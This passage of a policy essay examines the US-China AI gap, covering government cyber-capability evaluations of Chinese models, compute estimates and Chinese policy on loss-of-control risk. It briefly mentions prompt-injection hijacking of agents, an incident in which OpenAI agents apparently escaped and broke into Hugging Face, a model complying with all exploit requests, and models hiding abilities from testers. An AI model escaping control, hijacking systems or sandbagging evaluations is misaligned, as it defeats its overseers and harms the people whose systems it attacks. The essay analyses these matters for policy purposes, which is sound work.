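CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips. Those controls would look like a failure if Chinese models appeared equal to American ones, while a narrow American lead would make it easy to argue for more controls. Chinese readers therefore have good reason to ask how far CAISI would go to find a gap.

Some of CAISI's choices favour the American side. It ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos, Opus and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. That is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the public cannot buy those versions. Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, the test on which GLM-5.2 did much worse than its maker claimed.

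CAISI also published findings favorable to Chinese models, which a propagandist would have left out. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take over an agent, and reported that none of the publicly known attacks had worked on it. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI had described growing depth in China's AI sector. Most of the tests are public and GLM-5.2's weights are free to download, so a Chinese institute such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory could repeat much of the work and show if the results were badly wrong.

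A second government had a hand in the next test. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 a week after its launch. It outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained well below the best American models:

- On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 on average.
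- In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The strongest models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.
- Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, against six and seven out of ten for the best two models.

This verdict is not neutral either, because Britain is an American ally. It is also narrow, since the institutes' overall score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the lead has been "all but erased". The press mostly looked at how well models build web pages, which is a different skill from breaking into networks.

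### Seven percent of the largest site

The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has computing power equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American site. That implies the American site has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. The estimate is based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures, and the difference would still be very large even if it were off by a good margin.

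China could spread its chips over many sites, but the outlook for Huawei's total production is no better. The supply of fast memory limits how many AI chips a company can make. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundredfold advantage in computing output, down from roughly two hundredfold in 2026.

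Chinese engineers at the 2026 World AI Conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Sun had told the legislature almost the same thing in 2024. Asia Society adds that Chinese developers still depend largely on recent Nvidia hardware, accessed through partners abroad, to train frontier models. A count of chips inside China therefore understates the hardware its developers can use, and they could lose much of it if Washington closes that route.

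The most detailed Chinese account came from Liang, in minutes of a meeting with investors that leaked in July 2026. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported their contents, which neither Liang nor the company had confirmed. According to the minutes, DeepSeek trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months and had about a twentieth of their computing power. Its chips were equivalent to roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H series, and most had arrived in the previous two months. Liang hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months, but said that the company could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones even if it spent all its new money on chips.

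Liang's assessment is gloomier than anything CAISI has published. Liang was raising money for chips and so had a reason to stress the shortage. Liang may also have been thinking of American companies' unreleased models, which CAISI's comparison leaves out. At least one state body was in a good position to hear the assessment, because a national AI investment fund had joined the financing round that closed in May.

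The minutes record a more optimistic view of Huawei. Liang considered its newest large system comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and thought production was the main constraint. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested a related claim, that four Huawei chips can match one from Nvidia. They found it reasonable for running a finished model, but estimated that training one takes eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. They also estimated that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer chips and, in theory, around five days on the same number of Nvidia's best.

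Domestic chips can train large models, but slowly. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this feasible, though the result is not a frontier model. Reports that limits on chips and on copying American models are delaying GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 would be consistent with this, but developers postpone models for many reasons.

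### Who turned out to be right

The leaders' statements have proved the most accurate. Xi and Li Qiang named chips as a weakness in 2025, and every later measurement supports this. Claims about basic research are harder to check because none of these tests measures it. Party media were right about open-weight models, where even the rival government's testers ranked a Chinese model first, and largely right about price.

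Accounts that treated R1 as proof that computing power had stopped mattering were wrong, and the claim that the gap had largely disappeared holds only for the easier tests. The MIIT institute's 75 percent figure can't be confirmed or refuted without its scores. The gap plausibly narrowed between 2023 and early 2025, but it has changed less since then than headlines suggested. CAISI found in May 2026 that American frontier models tend to lead by about eight months, and GLM-5.2 reduced that lead only slightly.

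### Where a country that is behind should look

If American models reach each new ability first, the easiest way for Beijing to learn of a new danger is to watch American companies. The delay before Chinese models catch up then gives it warning. A Chinese ministry official who read in February 2026 what Claude Opus 4.6 could do to a computer network had about four months before anyone could download a Chinese model of similar skill. Beijing can't rely on the delay being that long each time. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Kimi K3 was still far from matching it, but the next jump could take a Chinese laboratory much less time.

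Believing that China is behind also makes it easy to neglect Chinese models. Xiaomeng Lu thinks Beijing did this, according to DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech. But a model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 is much less capable than the best American models, yet it can sometimes take over a small, poorly defended company network from start to finish once somebody has given it access.

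Some dangers will not appear abroad before they appear in China. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten requests to develop working attacks, and it answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models did. A Chinese official would not learn either fact from Anthropic's reports, nor would they learn what happens when criminals can download, retrain and run a model this capable on their own machines. The strongest downloadable models are Chinese, so China is not following another country in this respect.

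## Whether warnings change policy

In China, a warning about AI usually goes through several stages before it becomes a rule. Experts describe the danger, somebody reports it to the leaders, who give a broad instruction, and ministries and standards committees turn that into guidelines, standards and sometimes law. The risk of losing control of AI is a good test of how well this process works. In September 2024, it was the last of 26 risks in a non-binding framework. By November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi* (求是), the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, was describing it as a possible threat to human survival.

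Every event in the table is public, but the reasons for most of them are not. "Documented" means that a text or an official links the event to an earlier step. "Inferred" means that only timing or similar wording suggests a link.

| Date | Step | Connection with earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The first national safety framework lists AI escaping human control | Starting point |
| December 2024 | TC260 drafts an emergency guide for generative AI services | Inferred |
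| February 2025 | AI security appears in the National Emergency Response Plan | Inferred |
| April 2025 | Xi asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Inferred |
| September 2025 | TC260 issues the final emergency guide; the second framework makes preventing loss of control a principle | Documented for the guide, inferred for the principle |
| January 2026 | The Cybersecurity Law's AI clause takes effect | Inferred |
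| May 2026 | Guidelines on agents list "loss of operational control" | Inferred |
| July 2026 | Xi repeats the April 2025 formula and mentions loss of control | Documented for the formula, inferred for the new phrase |
| September 2026 | The third framework adopts Xi's wording and describes disobedient models | Documented |
| 3 November 2026 | The planning agency promises a comprehensive law and life-cycle standards | Documented for the law, which it had promised in July; inferred for the standards |
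| 16 November 2026 | *Qiushi* publishes its essay | Documented; the essay quotes Xi's July speech |

In most documented cases, Xi speaks first and drafters repeat his words. The clearest case of a warning from below influencing policy is the third framework, where reported accidents changed the list of risks, though the framework is not binding. No public evidence shows which warning, if any, persuaded Xi.

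### Reports that outsiders do not see

The missing evidence may be in *neican* (内参), confidential reports that circulate only among officials. Ministries, think tanks, universities and the state news agency write them. A leader who takes one seriously may write an instruction on it, known as a *pishi* (批示), and the agencies concerned then have to respond.

Warnings from scientists can change policy quickly. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping that China had to keep up with foreign high technology. Two days later Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a prompt decision. Before the end of the year the leadership had approved a large state research programme, called 863 after the year and month of the letter.

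No comparable document on frontier AI is public. Several people could have written one, including the intelligence minister, CAC's leaders, and scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Zheng Nanning lectured the Politburo in April 2025, but Xinhua published Xi's remarks but not the lecture, so outsiders can't tell whether Zheng mentioned loss of control. The lack of a public report is weak evidence either way, because any such report would be secret.

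### AI in the national emergency plan

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes, defined as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

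The list entry shows that emergency planners are supposed to monitor AI, but not which accidents they have in mind. Network data security is also on the list, and most data leaks cause no deaths, so a place on the list doesn't imply that planners expect AI to kill people.

The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for signs of one, responding and rescuing people, and helping the area recover. TC260 used the same phases in its guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four grades of severity, covers backdoors, tampering and AI-generated cyberattacks, and recommends automatic monitoring of what users type and what the model answers. A provider that followed it might notice a customer using its chatbot to write malware, but would be less likely to notice a problem with an unreleased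 model, because no customers are using it.

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at Chinese universities, want to fill this gap with frontier safety policies. They first circulated the proposal in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. Under such a policy a developer commits itself in advance to three things:

- which dangerous capabilities it will test for, and how often
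- which test result counts as crossing a threshold
- what it will do when a model crosses it

Writing the policy belongs to the first phase of emergency management, and running the tests belongs to the second. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a building code, which makes a fire less likely, rather than a fire escape. They recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to write the policies and run the tests.

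China has foreign examples to copy. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's voluntary code asks developers to define at least one level of risk that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models might pass it. Such an estimate would be very useful to emergency planners, who otherwise learn about new capabilities only when they arrive.

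Chinese companies have already made weaker promises. In July 2025 they updated their voluntary commitments from 2024, and five more companies signed. The signatories pledged to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields". DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking without publishing the results. But the commitments that Zhang and colleagues quote contain no thresholds, so a company could keep them regardless of its test results.

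The numerical limits in the 2025 filing standard are weak evidence that regulators are willing to impose rules based on capability. The limits apply to forbidden answers and wrongly refused questions, so a model with expert hacking skills could meet all of them.

### The planning agency's promise of a law

On 3 November 2026 the planning agency, NDRC, held a press conference on the five-year plan that runs to 2030. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, announced four groups of measures on AI, which 每日经济新闻 reported at length:

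- **Rules.** The government will speed up a basic, comprehensive AI law and write further laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. It will set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, and review the rules regularly because the technology changes so fast.
- **Supervision.** Companies will get transition periods, compliance advice for their industry, and regulatory sandboxes with procedures for applying, testing and leaving.
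- **Shared responsibility.** Departments will coordinate better and accept each other's regulatory findings. The government will encourage developers and operators to disclose risks promptly and report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative.
- **Effects on society.** Officials will monitor job losses and act on discrimination by algorithms, deepfakes, leaks of private data, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

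The phrase "life cycle" matters most for frontier AI because binding standards for development could cover models that a company never releases. Wang said that safety should be addressed during research and development as well as use.

However, Wang gave no date for the law and no capability level that would trigger stricter rules. Encouraging companies to report incidents is also weaker than the duties some of them already have. Much of the statement was about lowering the cost of compliance.

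The law has been delayed for years. The State Council put an AI law on its annual legislative plan in 2023 and 2024, then dropped the specific entry in 2025. TMTPost (钛媒体) reported that on 31 July 2026 the planning agency's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the government would speed the law up. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, according to The Straits Times. The day after Wang spoke, Caixin noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

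The promise was at least three months old by November. The plan for a law was older than any of the warnings in the table, so the warnings didn't start it, though they may have revived it.

Standards could arrive sooner, since Chinese officials know how to write them when they agree on the content. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that the industry ministry had counted nearly 200 key AI standards by August.

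Wang did mention this year's accidents. Sina Finance quotes Wang as saying that there had been several AI safety incidents around the world, and that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international one. The model was presumably GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used after OpenAI's agents broke in. Wang concluded that countries should coordinate their warnings, responses and safety standards. The planning agency evidently knew about the accidents, but Wang used them to argue for international cooperation rather than a stricter law at home.

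### The Qiushi essay

The strongest language appeared two weeks later, on 16 November, in Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), a three-part essay in *Qiushi* on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan is probably a pen name.

The first part sets out four challenges. AI improves by itself, so traditional assessments cannot predict what it will be able to do. Its risks cross borders. Rich countries dominate the industry. Qing cites World Bank figures that give them 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of venture capital. Countries also disagree about values, which makes it hard to agree on red lines.

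Qing's warning about survival comes under the second challenge, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself), AI could develop goals people don't expect and even create major risks to human survival. Qing calls this more alarming than the other dangers but gives it one sentence and cites no incident.

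The second part criticises existing governance as slow, fragmented and poorly enforced. Qing gives the example of flaws in open models that companies use worldwide. In 2026 the same flaw harmed companies in dozens of countries because governments had different reporting rules and could not share information in time. Qing also attacks unnamed countries for repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

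In the third part, Qing proposes tools that detect risks faster, flexible rules that let each country choose its own approach, safety red lines that nobody may cross, and computing power and training for developing countries. Qing repeats Xi's formula on monitoring, warning and emergency response almost word for word, and suggests that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

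These remedies don't address the most alarming risk. A joint flood-warning project would do nothing to stop a model from escaping, although Qing argues that small projects build the trust needed for harder ones. The essay contains no instructions for Chinese ministries and doesn't name any Chinese developers.

The change in tone is still significant. On 24 July the journal's website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's accident. Zhong compared the escaped models to a student who climbs out of an exam and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI getting completely out of control at 10 to 20 percent, but also Yann LeCun, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. The commentary concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real. Four months later, in the printed journal,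 Qing stated the signs of escape as fact and cited no sceptics.

On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the section on challenges with the sentence on survival unchanged. An official who wants stricter rules on frontier models can now quote the party's journal, so the argument is much safer to make.

### Anthropic's call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI to allow more time to manage its risks. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Amodei also urged Washington to tighten chip controls on China and to crack down on distillation by Chinese laboratories.

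Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The Global Times editorial said Amodei's true aim was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global governance. An expert called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless" in a Global Times report carried by People's Daily Online, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was less personal, saying that stoking fear, confrontation and cut-throat competition would harm the global governance of AI, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor* (2026).

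The Global Times editorial has a point about the chips, since a proposal to slow down together sounds much less neutral when its author also wants one side to have less hardware. But the editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", which only makes sense if those risks exist.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) covers both positions. The editorial appeared within days of Chen Yixin's essay on AI and national security and of the third safety framework. The positions are compatible because a government can require safety tests without limiting development. Zhong had made the same argument in July, writing that the answer was to govern AI faster and certainly not to stop developing it. A country that is behind also has a reason to oppose a pause, which could keep it behind. President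 Trump, whose country is ahead, rejected a slowdown too.

The two positions conflict only when a control restricts development. If a Chinese model crossed a red line and its developer had to suspend work for three months, China would slow down while its rivals carried on. Beijing has not yet had to decide publicly whether to enforce such a suspension.

### How seriously does Beijing take severe risk?

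Some of the evidence suggests that severe risk has become a real concern for Beijing. Language about it has moved from an expert document to Xi's speeches and the party's journal. Much of the material, including a technical guide to emergency response, is in Chinese and written for officials or engineers, so it is probably not meant to impress foreign diplomats. Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told AFP that recent jumps in capability, accidents that acted as "warning shots" and the automation of AI development had all made the technology a higher priority for Beijing.

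Tse also thinks Chinese policy focuses on harms that people already suffer. Tse says Beijing sees AI as very useful and manageable through regulation, like electricity or the car, and not as a "god-in-a-box". Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that the effect of unsupervised agents on cybersecurity would rank very high among the government's worries. This fits the binding rules, which deal with political content, software flaws and damage to networks.

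It also fits how Chinese lawyers explain the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates an article from the party newspaper Guangming Daily by Zou Xuegeng, a law professor in Beijing. Zou's main example of the risks is fraud by criminals who use face-swapping and cloned voices.

A more cynical reading is that the warnings serve diplomacy. China founded a world AI organisation in Shanghai in July and wants developing countries to support it. Wang and Qing both argue for such a body on the grounds that no country can handle the dangers alone. Qing's essay appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, but the timing is weak evidence because *Qiushi* comes out twice a month and the two leaders met often in 2026. Diplomacy explains the complaints about export controls better than it explains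 the sentence on human survival, which Qing could have left out without weakening the case for cooperation.

The second reading explains most of what the government has done so far, and the first explains much of what it has begun to say. The two readings could also merge. A model that breaks out of a laboratory and attacks a power grid is both a loss of control and a cyberattack, and Chinese agencies already have powers and staff for cyberattacks. The government is more likely to delay acting on severe risks that don't look like hacking, such as a model that helps with a pathogen or hides its abilities from testers.

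### What a binding trigger would look like

A rule that turned warnings into action would need a measurable threshold, a compulsory test, an authority to receive the result, a deadline and a consequence. It would also have to apply before release and cover models that a company uses only in-house.

For example, regulators could base a rule on the simulated attack on a company network that British and American testers gave to Kimi K3. Any developer whose model completed the attack in at least three of ten attempts might have to tell CAC within two days, restrict access to the model and wait for approval before releasing it. Kimi K3 succeeded only once, so the rule would not have applied to its developer, but it would have applied to the developers of the two best American models, which succeeded six and seven times.

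Ten attempts are too few for a fair decision. A model with a true success rate of 30 percent would succeed fewer than three times in about 38 percent of such tests, and its developer would have no duty to report. Regulators would have to require more attempts or lower the threshold, and also check that the model was performing at its full ability.

China has no rule of this kind. These are the nearest equivalents:

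| Rule or proposal | What sets it off | Consequence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Offering an opinion-shaping service to the public | Safety assessment | A test of dangerous capabilities |
| Incident measures | Serious damage | Report within hours | Any action before the damage |
| Draft export list | Computation, size, ranking or certain functions | Registration now, a ban or licence if adopted | A safety test; any effect on use inside China |
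| Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines | Dangerous capabilities | Suspension of work | Legal force |
| "Trigger-based" regulation in the five-year plan | Not specified | Not specified | Nearly everything |

The export list comes closest in form, but a developer could train a model far above its limits and use it domestically without triggering any response.

The last entry leaves the most room for change. According to the news portal Phoenix, the five-year plan calls for exploring sandboxes and "trigger-based" regulation (触发式监管) as new ways to supervise technology. Under trigger-based regulation, officials presumably leave a new business alone until it meets some condition. This could become the rule that Zhang and colleagues want if the condition were a test result, but if it were an accident, regulators would act only after the harm that a warning is supposed to prevent.
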